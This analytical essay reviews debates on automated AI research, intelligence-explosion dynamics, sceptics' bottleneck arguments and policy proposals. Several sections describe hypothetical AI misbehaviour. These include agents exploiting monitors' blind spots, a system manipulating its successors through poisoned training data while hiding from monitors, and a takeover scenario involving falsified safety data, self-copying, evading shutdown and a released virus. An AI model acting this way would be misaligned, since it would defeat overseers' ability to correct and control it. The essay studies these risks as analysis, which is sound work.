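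The starting figure isn't extreme, since Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could generate ten times as many tokens a day. People already read very little of agents' work. Pistillo and colleagues use Anthropic's figures for its most-used internal platform, where AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, or one or two in every thousand. People read about 50 of the flagged transcripts, which is at most about one in a million of all transcripts.

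That doesn't prove that oversight has failed. The head of a large company doesn't read everything employees write either, but relies on managers, auditors and results. Lermen's argument therefore depends less on the volume of text than on whether people can trust the AI systems that read it for them.

If agents produce five dangerous transcripts a week and a monitor misses one in a hundred, one gets past the monitor about every five months. If the misses are random, the company will probably catch the same problem another time. But a monitor may share blind spots with the agents it watches, and then it would miss the same kind of problem every time. An agent that knew the monitor's blind spots could also exploit them.

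People may get worse at checking as they do less of it. Lermen cites research on other automated systems, whose operators tend to stop double-checking after the machine has been right a few times. Favaro and Clark quote an Anthropic employee describing days when everything breaks and the employee no longer knows what they have been doing. Pistillo and colleagues warn that if people also stop choosing the research questions, they may lose sight of which goals the agents are pursuing, and why.

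Research progress could make monitoring harder even if no AI system meant harm. Many monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Researchers have trained models that reason in internal numbers instead of words. Lermen suggests that automated researchers might adopt such a method because it was more efficient. The monitors would then lose one of their best sources of information.

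There is also evidence that AI reviewers can improve on people. Favaro and Clark report a retrospective test of the automated reviewer that now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code. It would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of claude.ai, all of which the company's engineers had let through. But those bugs were unintentional, so the test gives little indication of how the reviewer would do against a system that was hiding something.

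This mechanism belongs to the third route because it depends on how much of the work and checking people have handed to AI, regardless of when that happens. A fast takeoff would make it worse but isn't required. A laboratory that nobody understands might still produce safe systems, so the size of the risk depends on how likely the systems are to go wrong.

### AI systems that train their successors

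In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Jack Clark describes a possible future in which each version of Claude builds the next "without human involvement". A flaw in one version could then reach the next by accident or by design.

Automated research could make a small flaw worse by accident. For example, a model might occasionally give too much credit to answers that sound confident. If developers use it to grade the next model's answers during training, they will reward the next model for sounding confident, and that model may become an even worse grader. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) points out that some failures have no tests, because they are new or seemed too minor to measure in weaker models. They could still become dangerous in more capable models.

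The risk depends mostly on whether each generation makes the flaw more or less common. Suppose that a model behaves badly in one task out of 10,000. If the rate doubles with each generation, it reaches about one in ten after ten generations. If it halves each time, it falls to about one in ten million. Favaro and Clark consider both directions possible. Rare misalignment might compound until people lose control, or the models might be aligned and capable enough to find solutions that people have missed. Even if the rate were falling, people would still have to find that out.

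The deliberate case demands much more of the first system. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), which sets out a scheme for classifying and testing this kind of behaviour, calls it successor system manipulation. It covers attempts to make a model's goals, values or capabilities outlast the model itself, for instance by planting misleading examples in data that developers will use for training. Four things would have to be true of the first system:

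- It has aims that its developers did not intend, and it cares what later systems do. A system that wanted only to finish its current task would have no reason to interfere.
- It understands that its work will shape a successor.
- It has enough access to alter the training data, the grading or the safety tests, and enough skill to get the effect it wants.
- It can keep all this from people and monitors, and its many copies don't give one another away.

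Small differences of opinion about these conditions lead to large differences in the final estimate. Someone who gives each condition a 50 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, ends up at about 6 per cent, while someone who gives each one 80 per cent ends up at about 41 per cent. Someone who expects companies to use the first systems despite their flaws, in thousands of copies and for many projects, might put the chance of at least one success higher still.

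The first and third conditions are the most open to doubt. Nobody knows how often training produces lasting aims of this kind. A system that had such aims might fail to pass them on, because it would face the same difficulty as its developers, who don't know how to give a model exactly the goals they want. Even then, the successor could end up with a third set of goals that people would find just as unwelcome. The first system could also do damage without passing on any goals, by slowing down the research that would have exposed the problem.

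Lermen is most worried that such a failure might be impossible to undo. Today a company can return to an earlier model, retrain a faulty one or pause. A misaligned system much more capable than people might prevent all three. In an illustrative scenario, the system feeds researchers false data that make safety look better than it is. It then earns money and rents computers elsewhere, so shutting down one data centre no longer stops it. Later it breaks into rival laboratories. Finally, it builds robots to maintain its power supply and uses a virus to make an organised human response less likely.

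Lermen points out that AI systems have already done some of the early steps separately, such as acquiring cryptocurrency and copying themselves to another server in controlled tests. The later steps require abilities that no current system has. The scenario also depends on every safeguard failing at about the same time, and people could still cut the power until quite late.

How soon the point of no return might come depends on the speed of the takeoff. Lermen's simple model gives steady exponential growth, the borderline case where r equals 1. Lermen calculates that effective computing power, the combined effect of more chips and better algorithms, already doubles about every 3.7 months. At that rate, going from human-level to strongly superhuman research would take about two years if it required a hundredfold increase, which is only a guess. For the window to be only a few weeks, automation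 would have to make growth much faster, as in a software intelligence explosion.

The risk that AI systems pass on a flaw to their successors depends mainly on AI autonomy, so it also belongs to the third route. It doesn't require a fast takeoff, but a fast takeoff would increase it by fitting more generations into each year and making each generation more capable. Early automation also increases the risk if developers would have used the extra years to make the first system safer.

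### Power in the hands of whoever leads

Automated research could be dangerous even if AI systems did exactly what their owners wanted. Chan, Winter and colleagues argue that the checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-act everyone else. If automation let the leading laboratory work ten times faster, a six-month lead would amount to five years of progress at today's pace.

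A state might use such a lead to turn a small military advantage into a decisive one, perhaps in cyberattacks. A group inside a company or government with secret access to the best system could use it to persuade or manipulate the officials who would otherwise restrain the group. Over a longer period, a government that automated its own work would need fewer people's cooperation, so fewer people could block an abuse by refusing. Chan, Winter and colleagues add that rivals who saw a decisive lead coming might threaten or attack first, which would be dangerous even if the lead never appeared.

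Competition for the lead could also make the loss of oversight worse. If a project takes ten days, including one day of human review, skipping the review saves a tenth of the time. Once AI does the other nine days' work in an hour, skipping the review saves almost all of the time. Pistillo and colleagues expect this growing incentive to push companies into giving up the last human checks, especially if an early advantage could become permanent. Favaro and Clark write that Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. They think a pause by one company alone would mainly change which company was in the lead.

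But the lead might not last. Capabilities can spread to rivals through imitation, published research and cheaper models, and a rival who reaches the same point six months later will speed up as well. Chan, Winter and colleagues acknowledge that this spread could preserve checks on power, and that AI could make the world more stable where it helps defenders more than attackers. Whoever led would also need time to turn better software into factories, soldiers or political control.

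Whether using AI to seize power counts as a catastrophe depends on the definition. A permanent worldwide dictatorship might count as a loss comparable to extinction, but an estimate of extinction risk alone would mostly exclude it. Someone who expected researchers to solve alignment would lower their estimate of the risk from misaligned successors, but not of the risk that a person uses AI to seize power, since an obedient system is more useful for that purpose.

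Of the four mechanisms, concentration of power depends most on a fast takeoff. If progress stayed steady, the leader's advantage would stay roughly the same and rivals would have time to respond. Delay would help only if governments used the time to build stronger checks. AI would have to replace people who might refuse to do the work, but it wouldn't need aims of its own.

### The measures that Clymer and colleagues propose

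The policy paper by Clymer and colleagues came out of a two-day workshop for 20 participants held by the Safe AI Forum, which brings together scientists from different countries. In 2024, international scientists had proposed a red line under which no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. They hadn't settled what would count as meaningful approval, and the workshop tried to work out the details.

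Clymer and colleagues set separate thresholds for the risks of automation and the risks of speed. A company reaches the first when losing its AI agents would reduce its productivity in software research more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. The second is met when AI agents can quickly improve, for example within a year, to the point where they could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They would have to do this with help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills, and with less than a hundred times the computing power that leading developers use for training. The paper proposes two measures for each threshold.

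| Needed before | Danger | How it could happen | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First threshold | Sabotage of safety work | Agents corrupt training data, falsify safety experiments or fail to report another system's harmful behaviour | Developers thoroughly understand how they train, test and safeguard their systems, even when AI does the work |
| First threshold | Unauthorised use of the company's computers | Agents use chips meant for experiments to study how to evade monitors or to copy themselves elsewhere | Developers install tools that detect serious misuse of computing power |
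| Second threshold | Safeguards and governments falling behind | Capabilities grow inside a company before officials know about them | Developers quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks, including those from systems they use only internally |
| Second threshold | Spread of dangerous systems | Thieves take the software, or agents copy themselves out, and the systems keep improving | Developers secure their software against AI systems, insiders and well-resourced attackers |

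Some companies may already have passed the first threshold. If AI agents double what each person produces, giving them up would halve output, roughly as laying off half the staff would. Favaro and Clark think the fourfold uplift from Anthropic's staff survey was somewhat too high, but anything much above twofold would probably be enough to pass the threshold. If so, the first two measures are due now.

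The first measure is also the hardest to reconcile with Lermen's numbers. Clymer and colleagues want developers not to rely on AI systems to judge safety evidence without compelling reasons to trust those systems. But if agents produce 10,000 times as much as people can read, developers would have to choose which details matter for safety and read only those, and they might also have to slow the research down. The recommendation doesn't include a way for companies to learn what they should know at that volume.

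Clymer and colleagues don't claim that anyone will reach the second threshold, and they call the routes to it speculative. They suggest ways to watch for it, such as tracking scores on tests of dangerous abilities, but set no specific metric, because even a developer who sees improvement slowing can't be sure the slowdown will continue. Someone who expects that the gains from automating research won't compound could reasonably treat the last two measures as less urgent, but not the first two.

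The fourth measure could also worsen the concentration of power. Strong security protects dangerous systems from theft, but it also helps the leading company keep its lead. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that letting capabilities spread can strengthen defences and distribute power more widely. They still favour caution once AI can rapidly improve to catastrophic capabilities, at least until society has shown it can withstand catastrophic attacks.

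## The view that research automation will not compound

The fastest takeoff forecasts assume that once AI does the research, each improvement will bring the next one sooner. Some sceptics accept that AI may do all the research, but expect a shortage of chips, time or good ideas to prevent this acceleration. Others doubt that today's methods can automate research.

### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

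In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

If each advance in AI helped to bring about another one-fifth as large, all the later advances together would add only a quarter to the original one (1/5 + 1/25 + 1/125 and so on). If each were one-tenth as large as the last, they would add a ninth. AI would speed up progress a little, but most progress would still have to come from more people, chips and money. The loop sustains itself only if each advance brings about another at least as large.

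Naam's evidence comes largely from the AI companies. OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than Naam had expected from coding benchmarks. Token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, but experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If experiments scale as a fixed power of tokens, the exponent is about 0.1, and doubling the number of experiments would take more than a thousand times as many tokens. Anthropic reports that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining its pace of progress, which Naam takes as a sign that companies may need better AI just to maintain their current pace.

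The comparison of tokens with experiments is weaker than it looks, because if a shortage of chips limits the number of experiments, researchers may use the extra tokens to choose experiments better and analyse them more carefully. A count of experiments would not measure that gain. Naam also saw no sign in September that progress was speeding up, but METR reported a speed-up at Anthropic two months later. According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it. Some of the critics mentioned in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* think Anthropic's spending on chips explains the faster growth.

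Noah Smith's Noahpinion post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This doesn't settle whether research automation will compound, because the growth model already allows for harder ideas. Chan, Winter and colleagues think a larger research workforce would probably make up for the difficulty, whereas Naam thinks extra researchers contribute far less than such models assume.

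Naam calls the figure of five to ten tentative. He also points out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be the next to do so.

### Computing power for experiments

AI research uses computing power to run automated researchers, train new AI systems and do experiments. Some models of an intelligence explosion cover only one of these uses. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for instance, counts only the chips that run automated researchers and leaves open whether a shortage of chips for experiments or training could prevent an explosion.

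Whether research automation compounds depends on whether research labour can take the place of experiments. Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. A company with many more researchers might choose its experiments more carefully and so need fewer of them. Or it might have more good ideas than it has chips to test them.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. It is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of computing power to staff when staff become 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing power. An elasticity above 1 means that the inputs are substitutes, and one below 1 that they are complements. Suppose that labour and computing power start out equally important, and that automation multiplies research labour while the number of chips stays fixed. Total research effort then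 grows as follows:

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Research effort with 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 30 times | 2,550 times |
| 1 (the borderline) | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.5 (complements) | just under 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 (perfect complements) | no change | no change |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even infinitely many researchers could at most double research effort. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that software progress could then accelerate without limit only if improvements became easier to find as software got better. They find this implausible because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

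To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each company and year, they estimated the number of staff, the average wage, the price of renting chips and the computing power used for research. They then looked at how the ratio of computing power to staff changed as computing power became cheaper relative to staff.

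Their baseline calculation gives an elasticity of 2.58, which makes labour and computing power strong substitutes. Their other calculation replaces raw computing power with the number of experiments close to the size of the company's largest models, because an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one. This gives an elasticity of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make labour and large experiments perfect complements.

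The results differ because computing power got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. Suppose, for illustration, that wages double, the price of a unit of computing power falls to a tenth, and the largest models come to need 100 times as much of it. Relative to staff, computing power is now 20 times cheaper, but a full-size experiment is 5 times more expensive. The companies actually spent a growing share of their budgets on computing power. If the relevant input is computing power, which got cheaper, this looks like companies substituting it for staff. If the relevant input is large experiments, which got more expensive, it suggests that staff couldn't replace them.

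Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only one report of how a company divided its computing power, that OpenAI in 2024 spent a third as much on research as on training. They applied that ratio to every company in every year, which assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. The estimate of −0.10 therefore depends only on how staff numbers moved with prices, and Whitfill and Wu warn that it could be badly wrong. The baseline estimate falls just below the borderline, to 0.89, when they calculate chip prices differently. They also note that if the baseline were right, allowing for the size of the largest models shouldn't have changed the result.

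The best reply to the sceptics is that small experiments may be enough. If experiments a thousandth the size of the largest training run were informative enough, the same chips could run a thousand times as many. But a fixed gain like this raises the limit on progress only once. For progress to keep accelerating, automated researchers would have to rely on smaller and smaller experiments relative to the largest models. Chan, Winter and colleagues think more research could plausibly make small experiments more informative, but they call the evidence on computing power mixed and say that only more data can settle the question.

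### Work that AI can't speed up

A sceptic can accept that AI will do most research tasks superbly and still expect the remaining tasks to limit how much research speeds up. Suppose AI can't speed up 10 per cent of the work. If it does the other 90 per cent ten times as fast, a project takes 10 + 9 = 19 per cent of its original time, a speed-up of about 5.3. If it does that 90 per cent a hundred times as fast, the project takes 10.9 per cent of its original time, a speed-up of about 9.2. Even if it does the 90 per cent instantly, the project takes a tenth of its original time, so the speed-up can't exceed ten.

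*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) identifies human labour, data and computing power as possible bottlenecks. If AI agents can help with only some parts of research, adding chips to run more agents becomes less and less useful unless the human workforce also grows.

If AI cannot do 10 per cent of research work, that work limits the overall speed-up to tenfold, but this share may shrink. The limit rises to 20-fold if AI learns to do half of the remaining work, and to 100-fold if only 1 per cent remains. The sceptic therefore has to show that some tasks will remain hard to automate, not just that some are hard to automate now. The explosive growth in Davidson and colleagues' simulation also depends on such tasks being automated fast enough.

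Companies could also raise the cap without technical progress by dropping some of the human reviews. Even a cap of ten would do little to reassure someone who worries that governments could not keep up with AI.

### The time between generations of AI

The time one AI system takes to produce the next could also limit progress. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord of Oxford University calls this the generation time, the length of one pass through the feedback loop. Growth models usually treat improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately fed back into research. But a company may have to design, train and test a new model before that model can help with the research.

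Ord illustrates the importance of generation time with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

If no doubling can take less than three months, computers would go through only five doublings in the first four years, making them 32 times as fast as at the start. After that, their speed would increase 16-fold every year. The minimum time rules out infinite speed but still allows rapid growth.

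Ord shows more generally that if there is a minimum generation time, capability can't become infinite in finite time, however large the improvement in each generation. The growth rate can still rise for a while, either because generations get shorter or because each brings a bigger improvement than the last. Ord thinks it plausible that progress in an intelligence explosion would speed up as automation shortened the generations, then settle into fast but steady exponential growth once they could get no shorter, and finally level off near some ceiling. That ceiling might be well below the limits of intelligence, for example if current methods or training data left no more room for improvement.

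Training runs are the clearest example of a slow step, since they can take three months or more. In the growth model with r at about 1.4, the ninth doubling of software quality takes two weeks. If each generation of AI systems took three months, it would have to improve on the last by about six doublings to keep up. Developers could save up improvements and put them all into the next generation, but the AI systems doing the research wouldn't benefit until that generation was ready.

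Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest two ways around this. A company could keep refining the same model after initial training, or use more efficient methods to reach a given capability level with less training. They don't know how much progress either would allow. Ord expects some loops to remain much faster than others, because an AI agent can redesign the software around itself in seconds, while a new generation of chip-making equipment may take decades. But he thinks the fast loops would soon run out of improvements if the model itself stayed the same.

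Ord's argument is strongest against an infinitely fast takeoff, which he isn't sure any researcher in the field expects. It also weakens attempts to predict the whole course of an explosion from early data. In his example, a measure of AI capability grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. Someone using the usual equation might conclude that the measure was heading for infinity, but the figures also fit growth that never reaches it. Ord therefore suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times.

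### Many researchers at once

Even with unlimited chips and short training runs, a company might not be able to use millions of automated researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, asks how much research can happen at the same time. He imagines a robot factory trying to double its productivity. However many engineers it hires, it won't manage this in ten minutes, because they have to find, make and test improvements, and some steps have to wait for others.

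Growth models allow for some waste when many researchers work at once, but usually assume that each doubling of their number speeds up progress by the same proportion. Trammell adds a limit that depends on what he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. If a company has 20 million automated researchers but can coordinate only 100,000, the rest add nothing until this technology improves.

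What happens next depends on how fast that limit rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the research workforce, the usual growth model still holds.
- If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology that the researchers are improving, progress still explodes, but later.
- If it rises only fast enough to support steady growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

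This weakens the evidence from r, because past growth may show that returns to research effort were high when a few thousand people did the work, but not that millions of AI systems could work together as productively. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers usually limited past progress more than coordination did, so historical data contain little information about the limit set by coordination.

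He also gives reasons to expect automated researchers to coordinate better than human ones. Copies of an AI system can share code and experiment logs without years of training, which could bring a large one-off gain. Each copy may become more intelligent, and AI systems presumably won't leave to found rival companies. Copies of today's models tend to have the same biases, but developers may eventually be able to make teams of AI systems more varied than human teams. Trammell still expects that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, but he is unsure when it would happen and doubts whether anyone has shown that it will.

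Naam is more pessimistic in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* He argues that adding agents mostly helps solve many problems faster and does much less to make harder problems solvable. He thinks the gains in the experiments with larger teams look logarithmic or worse, meaning that each doubling of the number of agents adds at best the same fixed amount.

If each doubling of the number of agents added only a fixed amount of research output, the loop would not sustain itself when each software improvement needed a fixed percentage more research than the last. Suppose a company starts with 10 units of research output and needs 10 for the next doubling of software quality. Each doubling of software quality doubles the number of agents and adds 1 unit of output, but raises the amount needed by 10 per cent. After one doubling the company has 11 units and needs 11. After ten it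 has 20 and needs about 26, and after twenty it has 30 and needs about 67. Progress keeps slowing even though the company by then has about a million times as many agents.

Whether a team of AI agents outperforms a single agent seems to depend on the task. The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* describes 180 controlled experiments with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On financial analysis, which agents could split into independent parts, a team with a central coordinator did 81 per cent better than a single agent. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each action changes what is possible next, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse. AI research includes both kinds of work. Agents can test many variations of a training method side by side, but in a long line of investigation, each experiment depends on the results of the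 previous one.

Newer models may work together better than older ones. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, OpenAI now trains some of its models alongside other agents and gives them tools to exchange messages. In September the company announced that about 10,000 agents, working for 88 hours, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. That is strong evidence that large teams of agents can help with a hard, well-defined problem. To know how much the team's size mattered, we would also need to know how far a hundred of the same agents would have got.

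Trammell proposes an experiment to find how many agents can work on an AI research problem before adding more stops helping. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and compare their progress over a fixed period. They could also see whether better coordination tools raised that number.

### Doubts that today's methods can automate research

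Some critics think the debate about compounding takes for granted that AI can do the research by itself. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, calls the idea that AI will start producing better and better AI by itself "nonsense" in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*. He points out that computer systems that improve through feedback, including programs that imitate evolution, have existed for decades, but that doing the research for a more powerful successor is much harder. He argues that a system would also have to improve its own training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world.

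The software intelligence explosion that Eth and Davidson describe wouldn't need better hardware. Bentley's point about testing is harder to answer. The article also describes an AI system that made modest improvements to a language model over four rounds by trying out training techniques. Improving a score by adjusting known techniques falls well short of inventing new ones, and an AI system may raise a score by exploiting weaknesses in the test.

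Salvaggio raises a similar doubt, citing an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. The papers' human authors then graded the agents' work. The agents could build the software for the experiments, but didn't respond well to feedback or abandon approaches that had clearly failed. These failures are more serious than slowness, because more agents or more time wouldn't help if all the agents kept following the same bad idea.

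The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, disagrees. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within about three years. In his view, AI improves very quickly wherever a computer can check answers and give it thousands of rounds of practice, and AI research allows both. But Greenblatt found little AI research that takes few resources to check, and an experiment that takes weeks can't provide thousands of quick rounds of practice. Both Salvaggio and Patel could be right for now, because Salvaggio's evidence is about current agents and Patel's is about how quickly past weaknesses disappeared.

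A shortage of training data could slow progress even if AI learns to do AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even today's pace of progress beyond 2028. Developers can generate new data for mathematics and coding because computers can check the answers, but in fields such as biology, AI may have to learn from slow and expensive experiments. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* raises the possibility that AI will need new methods before it can learn as much from a few examples as people do. The data shortage could therefore delay AI that surpasses people at everything without delaying the first automated AI laboratory.

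### What the sceptics infer

These arguments affect timelines differently. Whitfill and Wu, for example, assume that AI can already replace human researchers perfectly, so the bottleneck they describe could appear no matter how soon automation arrives.

| Source of doubt | Effect on the date of full automation | Effect on progress afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Today's methods can't do research | Later, perhaps by decades | Depends on the new methods |
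| Some tasks resist automation | Later, until AI can do them | Little, unless slow steps such as waiting remain |
| Experiments need more chips | Somewhat later, because partial automation helps less | Could prevent acceleration |
| Each generation takes months | Somewhat later, for the same reason | Rules out infinite speed, but allows very fast growth |
| Large teams are hard to coordinate | Little, while teams are small | Slower, or no lasting acceleration |
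| The loop is five to ten times too weak | Somewhat later, if forecasts rely on the loop | Progress doesn't run away |

Few of these sceptics argue that catastrophe is unlikely. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu come closest. They worked on AI forecasts at Epoch AI and then founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, an interview with Patel, Besiroglu says talk of an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". More power mattered, but so did simultaneous changes in farming, transport, finance and cities, and he expects smarter AI to be one change among many. Patel describes the pair as expecting very capable AI in 2045 or later, and as thinking the whole "alignment" framing is wrong. Someone could share their doubts about an explosion without rejecting that framing, or vice versa. Erdil and Besiroglu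 also expect explosive economic growth, so their late dates don't reflect a belief that AI will matter little.

Bentley questions whether AI can build better AI, while Naam, Trammell, and Whitfill and Wu address the pace of progress. None of their arguments gives a probability of catastrophe without further assumptions about the effects of fast but steady progress. Naam, for example, expects AI to advance extremely quickly compared with almost any other technology. Smith takes no position on whether an explosion will happen, but doubts that it would be clearly more dangerous than the rapid progress already under way.

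Ord rejects the most extreme growth curves but still writes that AI improving AI "might be extremely dangerous", partly because bigger jumps between models would leave society no chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. He thinks this and other dangers might justify legal limits on monthly growth in AI capabilities, or compulsory pauses when capabilities reach certain levels.

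## Views on which short timelines and high risk come apart

As Ord's view shows, a person can accept one part of the usual story without the rest. Some people expect very capable AI soon and think society can manage it. Others fear catastrophe even if AI never automates research. Still others expect an abrupt takeoff, but only decades from now, or think takeoff would be safer if it started early. If these people came to doubt that AI will automate research, they would revise their estimates in different ways.

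### Soon but manageable

Dean Ball advised the White House on AI before he became OpenAI's head of strategic futures in 2026, as Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. In *Iron Makes Iron* (November 2026), published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional and presented as his own views rather than the company's, he distinguishes weak recursion from strong recursion. Weak recursion occurs when a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron, railways carried the materials for more railways, and engineers use software to write software. Strong recursion would occur if a technology could plan and carry out the development of its successor by itself. As far as Ball knows, this has never happened. Even people don't do this, because each generation passes on its knowledge but doesn't design better brains for its children.

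Ball thinks weak recursion could make AI advance faster over the coming year than ever before, and could make the best systems more dangerous in fields such as cryptography, biomedicine and chemical design. But he doesn't think this justifies a ban on using AI to improve AI, because the skills that would help someone design a poison would also help design new materials, and an AI system that finds a software flaw may only be finding one that a hostile government already knows about. He would instead require the largest companies to report incidents of lost control, secure their systems, undergo audits and let outside evaluators work inside their development teams.

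Ball takes a much harder line on strong recursion, in which AI controls the development of its successors with little practical human oversight. He thinks this is a bad idea however much it would speed up research, and he supports laws against it worldwide. People who are much more worried draw the line in about the same place. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Being Against Handoverism*, Amodei also says that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive leading models without meaningful human supervision. People can therefore agree about what is dangerous and still disagree about the risk, which also depends on whether companies will cross the line and how much harm fast progress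 could do before they reach it.

It is hard to tell whether they have begun to cross it. METR found a speed-up at Anthropic on well-specified tasks, but Ball suspects that human researchers usually specify them, working towards objectives set by managers. He therefore sees plenty of evidence for weak recursion and almost none for strong recursion. METR's account is similar. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people remain in control and mostly use AI as a research assistant, but it also quotes METR as saying there are "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

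The obvious reply to Ball is that weak recursion could gradually become strong recursion. At first a researcher writes a detailed plan for each experiment. Then she describes a goal and an agent writes the plans. Later the agent proposes ten goals and she picks three. Eventually she regularly approves a list that she has no time to read. A person specifies the work at every stage, but by the end this means very little. Ball himself had written in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (Hyperdimensional, February 2026) that the automation of AI research was unlikely to come as one recognisable event and had in some sense already begun. Mowshowitz also thinks there will be no single moment at which it starts, and that people will gradually lose the ability to change course.

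The distinction can still be useful if one stage turns into the other gradually, and Ball already insists that people must keep actual control, not just nominal control. But his position then depends on someone being able to measure actual control, and on companies being willing to stop when the measurement looks bad. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, quoted by Mowshowitz, observes that organisations tend to devote more and more of themselves to bringing about advanced AI, whatever they set out to do. If roon is right, the stage Ball calls ordinary leads toward the stage he wants to outlaw.

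In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues think the evidence supports rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but they are less sure how much this will speed up AI or how severe the risks will be. They recommend that governments specify in advance the thresholds at which automated research probably becomes too dangerous. Past a threshold, companies would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making further automation safer or spreading existing AI. They aren't certain that such pacing would do more good than harm, and they want the preparations to be cheap in case the danger never appears.

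A calm view can also depend on the loop not starting. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University argues that people should treat AI as a normal technology, whose effects society can absorb by adapting. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he says this holds unless there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. Someone who shares his view would have to reconsider it if they became convinced that the loop was about to start. Ball already believes that AI is speeding up its own development, but he stays fairly calm because he expects people to remain in charge.

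### Dangerous without the loop

The best-known argument that AI will kill everyone, made by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, may not need an intelligence explosion. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in the magazine Asterisk, called the explosion "load-bearing for everything that follows" and complained that the book hardly defends it. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to her review, points out that the AI in the book's disaster story can't improve itself much. It becomes vastly superintelligent only after humanity has lost power, and Yudkowsky and Soares chose this plot to show that their argument didn't need an explosion.

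Their argument has five main steps:

- People will eventually build AI that surpasses them at everything.
- Developers grow such systems by training and can't specify or control their values.
- Training for general ability gives a system goals of its own, which won't match human ones.
- Almost any goal gives a system reason to seek power and avoid being switched off.
- People get only one attempt at a system able to take over the world, because a failure would leave nobody to try again.

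*Contra Collier on IABIED* treats the first four as independent of takeoff speed, which is fair, since a slowly built mind could have the wrong goals too. The disagreement is over the fifth. Collier holds that if progress is slow and continuous, people will get more than one try. The reply compares the problem to deflecting an asteroid. Engineers would learn a great deal from earlier space missions, but they would still have only one chance to deflect this asteroid. Similarly, developers can learn from weaker AI systems that try to seize power and fail, but that doesn't give them experience with a system that would succeed.

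Both sides accept that practice helps but disagree about how much of what developers learn from weaker systems applies to the first system able to take over. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that this system would take over if developers had learned nothing beforehand. Someone who thinks developers learn enough from each weaker generation to cut this risk by a fifth gets about 38 per cent after two generations and 20 per cent after five. Someone who thinks each generation cuts it by only a fiftieth gets about 58 per cent after two and 54 per cent after five. If a slower takeoff means five generations of practice instead of two, it nearly halves the first person's estimate but lowers the second's only slightly.

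AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* makes the same point when it lays out the standard argument for AI risk. A superhuman system might gain the power to destroy humanity through an intelligence explosion, or simply by being extremely good at designing technology and at scheming, so the second possibility would remain even if the first were ruled out.

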